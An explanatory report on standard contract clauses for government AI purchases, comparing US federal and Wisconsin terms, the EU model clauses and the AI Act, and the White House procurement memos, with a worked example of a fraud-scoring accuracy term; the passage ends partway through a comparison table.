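# Standard contract clauses for government purchases of AI and what they enforce

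## What a standard clause is and how a government contract binds an AI supplier

A standard clause, also called a model clause, is contract wording written once for use in many purchases. Governments have long used such clauses for payment, inspection and termination. More recently, the European Union, several national governments and some American cities have written them for AI, or have advised officials on what AI contracts should contain. A clause binds a supplier only when a buyer puts it into a contract and the supplier signs. Its effect then depends on the rest of the contract and on what the buyer can do about a breach.

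### One purchase, from tender to use

On 3 July 2024 Wisconsin's Department of Workforce Development, which pays the state's unemployment benefits, signed an $18.2 million order for Google to help rebuild its claims system. The plan included a module in which "Google GenAI features" might assist adjudicators, the officials who settle doubtful claims. The work began with eight weeks of discovery, and the later modules depended on further agreements.

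Wisconsin bought from Carahsoft, a reseller in Virginia, rather than directly from Google. The purchase fell under a master agreement that Utah administers for a group of states. That agreement dates from October 2016, well before vendors sold generative AI to benefits offices, so the tender stage was long over when the agency placed its order.

The state's own standard clauses come from the Wisconsin Department of Administration's *Standard Terms and Conditions* (2019), a form that applies to all its orders. The state may cancel without penalty if the contractor breaks the terms, and the contractor must keep its records for six years after final payment and produce them for public-records requests. The form has no term on AI. Its non-discrimination clause covers the contractor's own employees and job applicants, so it would not protect a claimant whom the software treated worse because of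 her race.

Carahsoft's price quotation included Google's terms through a line on its second page, under which the customer "accepts Google flow down terms", with a web link and two exceptions, on publicity and indemnities. A buyer with two sets of terms needs an order-of-precedence term, which determines which document prevails in a conflict. The one in Wisconsin's statement of work ranks the state's addendum and the master agreement first, the statement of work next and the attachment describing Google's services last. But the next paragraph opens with "Notwithstanding anything to the contrary" and makes the state's use of Google's cloud subject to that attachment and the quotation. On a plain reading, this exception overrides the ranking for the cloud services the state was buying. A court might read the documents differently, since the main addendum also rejects any inconsistent terms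 that someone tries to add to it.

Many of these purchases go through resellers. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys centrally for federal agencies, announced that Google would supply its Gemini AI tools for $0.47 per agency (GSA, 2025). The reseller Carahsoft offers that deal through its own GSA contract and advertises terms that agencies don't have to negotiate individually. Citibot, a chatbot company, also reached public bodies in Texas through Carahsoft, which announced the arrangement in June 2025 (Carahsoft, 2025). In both cases, someone other than the office using the system settled most of the terms.

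### The ladder of force

AI procurement rules differ in what has to happen before a supplier has an obligation to anyone.

| Level | Example | What must happen before the supplier has a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | EU AI Act duties on makers of high-risk AI systems | Nothing more, where the legislature addresses suppliers directly. Otherwise an official must carry the rule into a contract |
| Procurement regulation | The US Federal Acquisition Regulation | An official inserts the clause that the regulation prescribes, and the supplier signs |
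| Mandatory clause | The standard US terms for commercial purchases | The supplier signs a contract containing it |
| Voluntary model clause | The EU model clauses for AI | A buyer chooses to use it, and the supplier agrees |
| Guidance | A White House memo to agencies | An official turns the advice into a contract term, and the supplier signs |

A standard clause can occasionally apply without being written into the contract. In the United States, one paragraph of the standard commercial terms applies automatically to very small purchases, even when an official pays by card and no clauses are written down. It voids any promise in a click-through licence that the government will cover the supplier's losses, unless the law authorises it.

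A mandatory clause can still be partly open to change. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the main rulebook for federal contracts, and the FAR Council's *Part 12* (2026) covers commercial products and services, the category that includes most off-the-shelf AI. Officials must include its standard clause, numbered 52.212-4, but they may tailor much of it to customary commercial practice, including the paragraphs on inspection, warranty and termination. They may not tailor the paragraphs that carry out statutes, such as those on disputes, payment and access to records. These fixed paragraphs protect public money and have little to do with how well a product works.

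Under the same chapter, a contracting officer (the official with power to sign, manage and end contracts) may add other clauses to a commercial contract only if the agency's own supplement to the FAR calls for them or the agency authorises a departure, called a deviation. The officer would therefore need one of these to use a foreign model clause on AI.

A class deviation covers a whole category of contracts. The government has recently used class deviations to rewrite the FAR, with agencies adopting the new text before formal rulemaking. For example, *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 33* has required Department of Defense contracting officers to use revised rules on disputes since 1 February 2026. *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, lists two batches of proposed rules so far, in June and September 2026, with a last batch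 due before the end of the year. Until the rulemaking ends, two contracts for the same AI product may carry different versions of the same clause.

In the older, codified clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Contract Terms and Conditions* (2023), the contractor promises to comply with all applicable federal, state and local laws. The newer deviation text omits that paragraph and keeps a short list of laws specific to government contracts. A supplier still has to obey the general law. But under the codified clause an agency could treat a violation in performing the contract as a breach and end the contract over it, while under the deviation text it would need to rely on some other term.

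### Which document wins, and how far down the chain it reaches

The federal order-of-precedence term ranks the parts of a contract in eight levels. The schedule of what the government is buying comes first, followed by the standard clause's paragraphs on disputes, payment and a few similar matters. Other contract clauses rank third and addenda fourth, and the codified version expressly counts software licences among the addenda. The standard clause's remaining paragraphs, including those on inspection and termination, rank sixth, below the addenda.

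So if the contract contained a special AI clause, that clause would take precedence over the supplier's usage policy, which sets rules on what customers may do with the system. But if the policy were part of a licence addendum, it would outrank the government's ordinary rights to inspect and terminate wherever the two conflicted. The specification, where an agency might state how accurate a chatbot has to be, ranks last.

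Precedence settles conflicts inside one contract. It does nothing about a company that never signed. Flow-down is the usual answer: a duty on the main contractor to put the same terms into its contracts with subcontractors. (Wisconsin's quotation used the phrase in the other direction, for a supplier's terms passing through the reseller to the customer.)

The FAR Council's *Part 44* (2026) forbids officials to make a contractor impose any clause on its commercial suppliers that is not on the federal list of flow-down clauses for commercial products. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2025), an industry association, counted four such clauses in 1995 and 27 in January 2025. The current text has 21, not counting alternate versions. They deal with matters such as human trafficking, whistleblowers, veterans and security, and none is about AI.

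An agency can try to get around this by making the main contractor responsible for the developer's conduct. GSA did this in a March 2026 draft AI clause, which it has since revised. The law firm Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs and gets its AI model through a click-through agreement it cannot negotiate. Under the draft, the company would be in breach if the developer failed to comply. The company might have no way to detect the failure and no leverage to make the developer fix it.

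### Checking and reporting

An audit right lets the buyer inspect or test the system, its records or the supplier's compliance. The standard commercial clause gives the government a limited version, the right to test what the contractor presents for acceptance, and the FAR Council tells officials to rely on the contractor's own quality checks as far as practicable. After acceptance, the government must raise a defect within a reasonable time and before the item's condition changes substantially, unless the defect caused the change. That rule suits a generator or a truck but works poorly for a hosted AI model, because the developer may replace the model several times during the contract.

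On larger contracts awarded without sealed bids, the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, may also examine records directly connected with the contract until three years after final payment. The contractor need not create records it would not otherwise keep, so if a company does not log its chatbot's wrong answers, this right does not require it to start. Agency heads can waive the right in some cases.

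Duties to give notice are even narrower. The contractor must tell the contracting officer about an excusable delay, such as a flood or a strike, and must return any overpayment with an explanation. The clause has no incident-reporting term, which would require the contractor to tell the buyer about a defined failure within a set time. An agency that wants to be told about harmful outputs or a data leak needs another part of the contract to require it.

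### What follows a breach

Suppose a federal agency runs a benefits chatbot under the standard commercial terms, and the chatbot tells eligible people that they do not qualify. If the agency has not yet accepted the service, it can reject the service and withhold payment. It can require the contractor to redo the work at no extra cost or, if that would not help, seek a lower price.

If the problem persists, the agency can move to terminate the contract for cause. It first sends a cure notice warning the contractor to fix the failure, unless the failure is late delivery. If the contractor does not fix it, the agency may end all or part of the contract and claim any remedies the law provides, and it owes nothing for services it has not accepted. The agency also reports the termination to a federal database of contractor performance, which may hurt a company that depends on government work more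 than losing the contract does.

Unless an express warranty provides otherwise, the contractor is not liable for consequential damages, meaning the further losses caused by a defect, when the government has already accepted the defective item. The cost of reopening thousands of wrongly refused claims would probably count as consequential damages, in which case the agency would have to bear it.

The government can also end the contract at any time without alleging fault, which is called termination for convenience. It must then pay for the share of work done and the reasonable costs of stopping. If a court or board later finds a termination for cause improper, it becomes a termination for convenience, which limits the government's risk in acting too soon. The standard clause gives the contractor no equivalent right to terminate. During a dispute, the contractor must "proceed diligently with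 performance", even if the dispute is about a use of the system that it believes the contract forbids.

Nearly all of this happens after a breach. Somebody has to notice it and prove it, and the appeal can take years. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, a critique of what she calls "regulation by contract", Tillipman (2026) points out that a contractor's eventual remedy is usually money. In her view, practical enforcement rests on the technical controls that a developer keeps after deployment, because a filter, unlike a claim for damages, can stop a use on the day it happens.

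A contractor that knowingly invoices while out of compliance may also be sued under the False Claims Act, a fraud law that allows triple damages. Private whistleblowers can bring these suits on the government's behalf, and Baker Botts counts 1,297 new whistleblower cases in fiscal year 2025. Because the suits concern false claims for government money, the Act doesn't compensate a person whom the chatbot misled.

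That person usually cannot sue on the contract either. A contract creates rights between those who sign it, and courts make an exception for outsiders mainly where the parties meant to give them enforceable rights. Being one of the many people a public service is meant to help is rarely enough. Whatever the contract contains, a wrongly refused claimant in Wisconsin can appeal the decision to a tribunal, and may have a case against the agency under anti-discrimination or constitutional law. But these challenges are against the agency, and the AI supplier may never have to appear.

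### Two American contract forms

Most federal contracts come under the Contract Disputes Act, which Congress passed in 1978. According to the Department of Justice's *Contract Disputes Act* summary, a contractor with a grievance submits a formal claim to the contracting officer, receives a final decision and may then appeal to an agency board of contract appeals or go to court. The government's own claims against a contractor also need a final decision. The *Contract Disputes Act* guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, notes that the contracting officer both represents the government as a party and rules on the claim. That puts the officer in an awkward position, but every contract under the Act includes this process, and suppliers don't have to bargain for it.

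An other transaction agreement lacks that default. Congress created these agreements to let agencies such as the Department of Defense, now called the Department of War, do research and build prototypes outside the ordinary procurement rules. The department's *OT Guide* (2023) says that the Contract Disputes Act does not apply and that no statutory process exists for disagreements over terms or performance. It says officials "may wish" to write a process into the agreement. The parties also negotiate who may terminate, what either side then owes and which terms also bind subcontractors. But prototype and production agreements above $5 million must provide for the Comptroller General's access to records, a requirement that does not apply to research agreements.

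This freedom can help a supplier bargain for a right to leave the agreement, or for limits on use that an ordinary commercial contract would not give it. The agreement can also leave both sides unsure where to take a complaint. McDowell, a procurement lawyer, calls this a "jurisdictional black hole" in *Within the Orbit of the Court of Federal Claims*, and proposes requiring a term that entitles the injured party to money, so that the Court of Federal Claims could hear the case.

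Other transaction agreements are no longer confined to unusual projects. A memo of 6 March 2025, cited on MITRE's *DoW Other Transactions* page, made them a default way to buy under the Pentagon's main software pathway. Someone reading a published AI term from a Pentagon deal cannot tell what would follow a breach without knowing which form of agreement the parties used.

### Three questions to put to any term

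AI terms vary a great deal in wording, and many sound protective. Three questions help to sort them:

- Does the term limit the supplier or the government? A duty to test for errors limits the supplier. A usage policy limits the government, and an "any lawful use" term removes that limit.
- Who can detect a breach? A promise about how officials will use a system means little if only those officials can see the use.
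- Whom does it protect: the buyer, the supplier or the people affected?

In its order for Google's services, Wisconsin promises that its use of them "will not intentionally cause harm to any End Users". The promise restricts only the state. Agency staff are best placed to notice a breach, and Google might see some of it through its cloud, but a claimant would see little more than a letter refusing her claim. Because the state makes this promise to the supplier's side, she would have great difficulty enforcing it even if she counted as an end user. In return, Google promises to defend the state against lawsuits by outsiders, but only over claims that Google's materials infringe somebody's intellectual property.

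## The European Union's model clauses for buying AI

The European Union's model clauses deal almost entirely with AI, which Wisconsin's standard terms did not mention. They set out what the supplier of an AI system must build, document, hand over and correct. Their use is voluntary, and a public body that adopts them attaches them as a schedule to its main contract.

### From Amsterdam to a European template

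The wording of the EU clauses started with the city of Amsterdam, which wanted contract terms that would oblige suppliers to provide the transparency that ethical guidelines for AI all called for. Naves (2023), in *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dates the city's terms to 2018, while *Public procurement conditions for trustworthy AI and algorithmic systems*, an account of the project, says the work began in late 2019. According to Prinsen and Naves (2023), in *Instruments for trustworthy Algorithmic Systems*, the city asked for technical transparency (how the system works), procedural transparency (how the supplier built it and how it is applied) and explainability (why it produced a particular result). The terms were one of several tools, alongside an audit framework and a public register of algorithms.

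The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. Jeroen Naves, a lawyer at the Dutch firm Pels Rijcken, then prepared a European version of the clauses in consultation with the Commission. He took the proposal's requirements for high-risk AI systems and added articles from the Amsterdam terms (Naves, 2023, *Drafting standard clauses for the procurement of AI*). Living-in.EU's *New Version of AI Clauses available for discussion* announced a peer review of the draft, so that public authorities across the EU could use the result.

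The first full version came out on 29 September 2023 in every EU language through the Public Buyers Community, a Commission-backed platform for procurement officials. The EU adopted the final AI Act in June 2024, and the clauses had to be updated to match it. The update is dated February 2025 and appeared on 5 March 2025. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* lists its three parts: a full version for high-risk AI, a light version for other systems, and a commentary on how to use them.

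The clauses have less official weight than their name suggests. Naves's 2023 draft was marked "not an official EU document". The current high-risk text, the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), has a softer disclaimer. It says that the Commission created the text as a working document that "does not reflect an official position", and that whoever uses it bears full responsibility. It was still a working document in May 2026, when a national official added the light version to the OECD's policy catalogue under the title *Model Contractual Clauses for the Public Procurement of Non-High-Risk AI* (2026).

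### What the supplier hands over, and when

The high-risk text has 21 articles and eight annexes. Its main duties are these:

| Article | What the supplier provides | When | What the buyer must fill in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Risk management | A record of risks, countermeasures and tests | At delivery, then each new version without delay | The system and its intended purpose (Annex A) |
| 3 and 15–17. Data | Well-governed data sets, and copies of them | Copies on first request | The data sets and each side's rights (Annex B) |
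| 4. Documentation | Technical documentation and instructions for use | At delivery and after each substantial modification | Nothing, since Annexes C and D list the contents |
| 5. Logs | Automatic records of the system's operation | At the end of the contract, or in real time if the buyer adds that option | Nothing |
| 6. Transparency | A system whose output officials can interpret | Before delivery | The measures (Annex E, blank) |
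| 7. Human oversight | Means to monitor, override and stop the system | Before delivery | The measures (Annex F, blank and optional) |
| 8. Accuracy and security | An "appropriate" level of both | From delivery to the end of the contract | Accuracy levels (Annex G, blank) and security measures (Annex H, aims only) |
| 13. Corrective action | A repair, and notice to the buyer | Repair to start immediately | Nothing |
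| 14. Explanation (optional) | Help in explaining a decision to the person affected | On first request | Whether to include source code |
| 20. Audit | Information, interviews and access to premises | Up to once a year, or on a substantial modification | Nothing in advance |

**Risk.** The supplier must look for known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in the intended use and in foreseeable misuse. The duty covers only risks that design, development or better technical information could reasonably reduce. The supplier decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the 2023 text, the supplier had to have "reasonably judged" it acceptable. The 2025 text drops "reasonably", which a buyer could have relied on in a dispute.

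The supplier must test the system before delivery against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, though the article does not specify who defines them. If the buyer asks, the supplier must also test in the buyer's environment, which matters because a system that works on the developer's data may do badly on a city's. But delivery happens when the supplier informs the buyer that the system is ready, so a buyer who wants to run its own acceptance test needs a term for it in the main contract.

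**Data.** The supplier must examine its training, validation and test data for bias, and ensure that the data are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. According to a drafting note, the article rests on the assumption that the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the data. A reseller of another company's large language model will rarely have that access.

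The rights over data are clearer. The buyer owns the data sets it provides and those the supplier creates or collects under the contract, including cleaned and labelled versions. The supplier may use them only to perform the contract, and must destroy them on request, unless Annex B provides otherwise. If an official leaves that part of Annex B empty, the stricter rule applies, so a company that wants to train other products on the buyer's records has to negotiate for that right. The buyer may also use the supplier's own data sets and demand a copy unless Annex B excludes this, as most developers would presumably insist.

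The model clauses are most complete on documents and logs. Annex C calls for a file that describes the main design choices, the origin of the training data, and any pre-trained components from other companies. The file should also include signed and dated test reports and the system's accuracy for the groups on whom the buyer will use it. An outside expert should be able to judge from the file whether the supplier has complied.

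The supplier must update the file at least after every "Substantial Modification", meaning a change that its initial assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If the developer of a hosted model swaps in a new version, the supplier could argue that it had planned the change and so doesn't have to update the file. Unless the buyer picks the real-time option, the supplier keeps the logs it controls and hands them over when the contract ends, although the buyer can demand any that it needs to check compliance.

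**Oversight.** The system must be designed so that officials can understand its limits, guard against over-relying on it, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it safely. The public body does not promise in return to assign anyone to this task or give them time for it. Buyers should proofread the template before attaching it, because it contains drafting errors. The article refers to "the following types of measures" but lists none, apparently a remnant of the Act's wording, and the definition of "Intended Purpose" refers to Annex B, although the space for it is in Annex A.

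Before delivery, the supplier must set up a quality management system with written procedures for design, testing, data and staff responsibilities. It must then carry out a conformity assessment, which here means checking its own quality system and documentation against the clauses. If it later has reason to think the AI system does not conform, it must start correcting the fault immediately and inform the buyer.

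If the buyer chooses the explanation option, the supplier must help it give affected people a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of a decision. The 2023 draft made this duty standard. It also required the supplier to identify the key factors behind a result and the changes to the input that would have produced a different one, such as approval of a refused claim.

The schedule is not a full contract and has no terms on payment, acceptance or applicable law. Its only liability terms are mutual indemnities for third-party claims over intellectual property, data protection or "equivalent rights", and it is unclear whether these would cover a discrimination claim. The schedule also lacks an order-of-precedence clause, so if the main contract ranks the vendor's licence above its schedules, the licence will override the clauses wherever they conflict. Nor does the schedule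 have a flow-down clause, which would require the supplier to pass its duties on to its own suppliers. Because the "Supplier" is whoever supplies the system under the contract, a reseller would owe all these duties itself, with no matching promise from the developer unless the reseller had negotiated one.

### A strong audit right and no incident-reporting term

The high-risk text includes the audit right as a standard term. The buyer may audit the supplier once per calendar year or in relation to a substantial modification, and may use an independent auditor. The supplier must provide the information the buyer requires, make staff available for interviews, and give access to its risk management system and premises. These rights go well beyond the testing right in the American commercial clause.

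The buyer records the audit's findings in a report and sets a reasonable deadline for repairs. A supplier that misses the deadline is "in default by operation of law". In Dutch law, this phrase generally means that the buyer can use its remedies without giving another warning. The remedies depend on the main contract and the national law that governs it. The buyer may also publish the audit's conclusions, so residents and other public bodies can learn of a failure even if it never reaches a court.

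The buyer pays the auditor. It also pays a reasonable fee for the supplier's costs, unless the audit reveals a breach. A dispute over the fee does not entitle the supplier to stop work.

The clauses still leave gaps. The list of what the supplier must provide does not expressly include test access to the running system, though a buyer could argue that "all information" covers test results. The right of access covers the supplier's premises but not those of a subcontractor or a separate model developer. An incident does not by itself trigger an audit, so a buyer that used its annual audit in January could not insist on another after a serious failure in March. It could still demand the information needed to demonstrate compliance.

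The clauses contain no incident-reporting term. The word "incidents" appears once in the articles, where a quality management system must include "procedures related to the reporting of serious incidents". That article does not name a recipient, set a deadline or define a serious incident.

The closest substitute is the supplier's duty to inform the buyer about a correction, which applies only if the supplier has reason to think the system no longer conforms to the clauses. If a system wrongly flags hundreds of people and the supplier considers that within its expected error rate, the supplier does not have to report it. A buyer that wants notice within, say, 24 hours has to write that requirement into the main contract.

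### The light version

The light version has 15 articles and is for systems that the Act does not class as high-risk but that could still affect people's safety or rights. Its official Dutch translation is the European Commission's *Modelcontractbepalingen voor overheidsopdrachten op het gebied van AI zonder hoog risico* (2025). The technical duties, including risk management, documentation, logs and a stop button, and the duty to correct faults are nearly the same as in the high-risk text. The light version omits the quality management system, the conformity assessment, the public register and the audit right.

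Under the light text, the supplier must still provide, on request, all the information needed to demonstrate compliance. But the buyer cannot insist on interviews or a visit, and it has no audit report it can use to put the supplier in default. The light text also lacks the high-risk text's article on costs, which bars the supplier from charging extra for the work the clauses require.

The light version is stricter in two places. It requires the supplier by default to help explain individual decisions and to cooperate in assessing the effect on fundamental rights, while the high-risk version includes these requirements only if the buyer opts in. This is probably because the Act already deals with explanations and rights assessments for high-risk systems. But the Act places those duties on the public body that uses the system, which may be unable to carry them out without its supplier, so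 an official buying a high-risk system should normally include both options.

Suppliers may resist the light version because it imposes more obligations than the law requires. Slaughter and May, in *Commission updates model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, questions how successfully buyers will impose it and notes that, even according to the commentary, it will not always be proportionate. Wall, in *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, thinks it is often excessive, for instance for a tool that drafts marketing copy without personal data. However, the commentary also suggests that buyers include audit mechanisms even for systems with no clear risks, according to Cooley's *Model contractual clauses for AI procurement in the EU*. Buyers who follow that suggestion have to take the audit article from the high-risk version.

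### What the AI Act requires anyway

Most of the duties in the high-risk text come from the AI Act. For high-risk systems, the Act requires risk management, data governance, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy, security, a quality system, a conformity assessment and corrective action. It places these duties on the "provider", usually the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name.

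Under the Act, national market surveillance authorities enforce these duties against the provider, and fines for breaching them can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Under the contract, the buyer can enforce them against the supplier without waiting for a regulator. If the supplier is a reseller, the contract may also bind a company that the Act does not treat as the provider.

Some rights exist only by contract:

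- The annual audit by the buyer, and publication of its conclusions.
- Testing in the buyer's own environment.
- Delivery of the full technical documentation. The Act has the provider keep it for the authorities, and entitles the user to the instructions for use.
- The handover of logs at the end of the contract, and the rights over data sets.
- The supplier's help in explaining individual decisions.

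The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were originally due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems, which include many used for benefits, policing and hiring. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and in August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Separate duties to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system have applied since 2 August 2026.

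The requirements for risk management, data governance and human oversight stayed the same. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only gave the EU more time. Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding.

The delay means that public buyers will depend on the contract for longer. Oregon State Bar's *A resource map EU model clauses for AI procurement* quotes the commentary, which describes the clauses as "intended to apply until the AI Act is fully applicable". The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, now puts that date in 2028. If a city signs a contract for a benefits system in December 2026, the contract will be its only source of these particular duties for almost a year. The period could be longer for older systems, because the Act as adopted in 2024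 gave providers until August 2030 to bring high-risk systems into compliance if they were already on the market and intended for public authorities.

Unlike the clauses, the Act sets a deadline for reporting incidents. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority once it establishes that the system is linked to the incident, or is reasonably likely to be. The provider has at most 15 days from learning of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

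Article 73 does not require the provider to tell the buyer about an incident. If the buyer discovers the incident first, the Act requires it to inform the provider and the authority. The rule covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect until the Act's other rules for those systems apply.

The Act also excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a police force or welfare office uses the same product for its ordinary work, the Act applies to that use. The clauses have no such exclusion, so a defence ministry could attach the high-risk text to a contract for target-recognition software. The supplier would then owe the duties only under the contract.

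That would improve the documentation and testing of the software without limiting how the ministry used it. No article mentions surveillance or lethal force, and the public body does not promise to keep to the intended purpose. For civilian bodies, such limits come from the Act's list of banned practices, which includes social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places.

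### An accuracy term with nothing to measure

A city might buy a system to score benefit claims for fraud. The Act would probably class the system as high-risk, because its high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. Annex G of the model clauses contains one instruction: "Describe here the required levels of accuracy." City officials who have never bought such a system might write that it must achieve a high level of accuracy.

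In the first year the system scores 10,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent. It flags 500 claims, catching 80 of the frauds and missing 20. The other 420 claims it flags, 84% of the 500, come from honest people. If accuracy means the share of claims classified correctly, the system is 95.6% accurate. The supplier can fairly call that high, but a program that never flagged anyone would have scored 99%.

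The single figure also doesn't show which groups are wrongly flagged most often. Suppose half of the wrongly flagged people belong to a minority that makes up a fifth of honest claimants. About 10.6% of honest claimants in that minority would be wrongly flagged, compared with 2.7% of other honest claimants.

The city now wants the supplier to fix the system. The duty to correct applies if the system does not conform to the clauses, but the supplier can argue that it does. An auditor can visit the premises and interview the engineers but has no threshold to compare the results with. If the auditor cannot establish a breach, the city cannot set a deadline for repairs, the supplier is not in default, and the city owes it a fee for the audit. The more general duties, such as examining the data for bias, might give the city an argument, but "appropriate measures" is vague enough for the supplier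 to defend itself.

A usable annex would set numerical thresholds. It might require that at least a third of flagged claims prove fraudulent, that the system flag no more than 2% of honest claimants, and that this rate for one group not exceed the rate for another by more than a quarter. It would also settle which cases count, how often the city measures, and who decides whether a claim was fraudulent. The city normally investigates only the claims that the system flags, so it would have to investigate a random sample of the others to learn how many frauds the system had missed.

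### Who fills in the blanks

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of procurement law, has criticised the clauses on this ground since 2023. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, he argues that the 2025 update changed almost nothing of substance. His main example is again the article on accuracy and security, which he calls "an empty shell" because it leaves everything that matters to one blank annex and one nearly blank one. He thinks the commentary does not help a buyer fill in these annexes.

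His larger argument is that standards bodies or suppliers will often end up writing the rules. A buyer can fill in a blank annex by referring to a technical standard, negotiating the content with the supplier, or asking bidders to propose it. Referring to a standard leaves the real decisions to standards bodies, whose procedures he does not trust to protect the public. He calls this "regulatory tunnelling". The other two options favour the supplier, because it knows the technology and the buyer usually doesn't. The few buyers with the skill to write good annexes would probably have written good contracts without the template. Other buyers may believe that attaching the clauses has dealt with the problem.

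He also warned that if companies could assess for themselves whether a system was high-risk, they might play the risk down, and the buyer would then use the weaker of the two versions. The final Act does allow a provider to conclude that a listed system poses no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people, as fraud scoring normally does.

The clauses are a template for buyers to complete, which answers the main objection. In 2023 the Public Buyers Community asked buyers to read the clauses carefully and customise them for each purchase. A single accuracy level could not sensibly apply to both a translation tool and a fraud score. Other parts of the clauses are also more complete than the article on accuracy. Annexes C and D specify the documentation in detail, and the audit article and the default rules on the buyer's data work without any additions.

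This answers the complaint that Annex G is blank, but it does not help a small municipality that has no data scientist to fill it in. The municipality gets one line of instruction on the question that determines whether it can enforce the accuracy term. Slaughter and May also find that the parties must supply much of the detail, including the key technical requirements, and that the commentary offers little guidance on how to do so.

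Referring to standards does not yet solve the problem either, since a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties was that the Act's technical standards were slow to arrive. Sanchez-Graells suggests a library of developed options for each annex. That would meet a good part of his objection, because an official could start from a competently written annex on fraud scoring. It would also be much easier to create than his broader proposal, an independent authority that would approve public purchases of AI and certify the standards behind them. In the abstract of a related article, he describes procurement as a "regulatory gatekeeper" by default and says he thinks it cannot perform the role effectively.

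### Evidence of use

There is little evidence of how widely public bodies have adopted the clauses. The community that publishes them asks buyers to report their use to Public Sector Tech Watch, an EU observatory. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, mentions more than 900 examples reported there, but these are examples of AI in the public sector, not contracts containing the clauses.

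Wall, an American attorney, wrote in 2025 that the clauses were rapidly becoming a reference for private companies, but he gives no figures. He also points out that a vendor can meet many of the same requirements with its existing security terms and certificates. Neither source describes a signed contract with a completed Annex G. Such a contract would show more about what the clauses achieve than the number of buyers who had attached them.

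## The White House memos on buying AI in the United States

The White House memos on buying AI tell the heads of agencies what their AI contracts must cover. They come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees spending and management across the executive branch. Unlike the EU model clauses, which are contract text with blanks for the buyer to fill, the memos contain no contract text, so each agency has to write the terms or borrow them from another agency.

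A supplier therefore cannot breach a memo. *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, by President Biden's budget director, Young (2024), states that it "does not create rights or obligations for contractors or the public". *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law journal article, calls OMB's related memos on how agencies use AI "intermediate instruments" that turn broad principles into procedures.

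OMB numbers its memos by fiscal year, and Young's is M-24-18. The memo's rules for AI that affects people's rights or safety took effect in December 2024, but its general terms covered only solicitations issued from 23 March 2025. Eleven days later, President Trump's budget director, Russell Vought, issued two replacement memos. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, covers buying AI, and *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, covers using it.

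M-25-22 withdrew the old memo immediately, but it applies only to contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency extends them. An agency that invited bids in the summer of 2025 therefore did not have to follow either memo's list of contract terms.

### The terms agencies must seek, and the ones they may skip

AGORA's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy, reproduces the list of terms. Some are requirements, which apply only "where applicable", and others are suggestions.

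| Term | What the contract would do | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Set out each side's rights in data and intellectual property | Must |
| Training on government data | Permanently bar the supplier from training public or commercial AI on non-public inputs and outputs without the agency's consent | Should, through the agency's own procedures |
| Privacy | Secure compliance with privacy rules when the system handles personal information | Must |
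| Portability and lock-in | Provide for knowledge transfer, portable data and models, rights to code written under the contract, or clear pricing | Must, though the measures can vary |
| High-impact uses | Secure compliance with the minimum practices in M-25-21 | Must |
| Testing and monitoring | Let the agency evaluate performance and risk regularly, for instance every quarter | Must |
| Performance of new versions | Make the supplier meet a standard before an update, or return to the old version | Encouraged |
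| New AI features | Make the supplier give notice before adding them | Should consider, where relevant |
| American AI | None; agencies are to favour AI developed and produced in the United States when they choose a product | Policy, within existing law |

The ban on training is recommended, not required. Agencies must have a process for handling government data, and the contract must follow that process, but the process only "should" include the ban. The ban also refers only to "publicly or commercially available" algorithms, so it doesn't cover a model that the supplier builds for government customers alone.

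The testing term is the strongest. When an agency runs its own evaluation, it must use data it has chosen, which should resemble real cases and stay hidden from the supplier so that the supplier cannot tune the system to the test. The supplier must give the agency the access and time it needs. The agency may instead let the supplier run the tests, but it must watch closely and, where feasible, get enough detail to reproduce the results.

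This term gives the agency access to the system but not to the company, unlike the audit right in the EU's high-risk clauses. For a benefits chatbot, access to the system is probably more useful, because the agency can test it on a few hundred old claims and count the wrong answers. But the memo doesn't set a minimum accuracy, so the agency has to write one into the contract, just as buyers using the EU clauses have to fill in the blank annex on accuracy.

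### What survived from 2024

Much of the commercial protection in M-24-18 carried over with little change, including the terms on ownership, vendor lock-in and testing with the agency's own data. The terms on harm to the public carried over less fully.

| Subject | M-24-18 (2024) | M-25-22 and M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | For AI affecting rights or safety, agencies must, as far as practicable, require notice of serious incidents within 72 hours or in a timely manner given their severity | No incident-reporting term |
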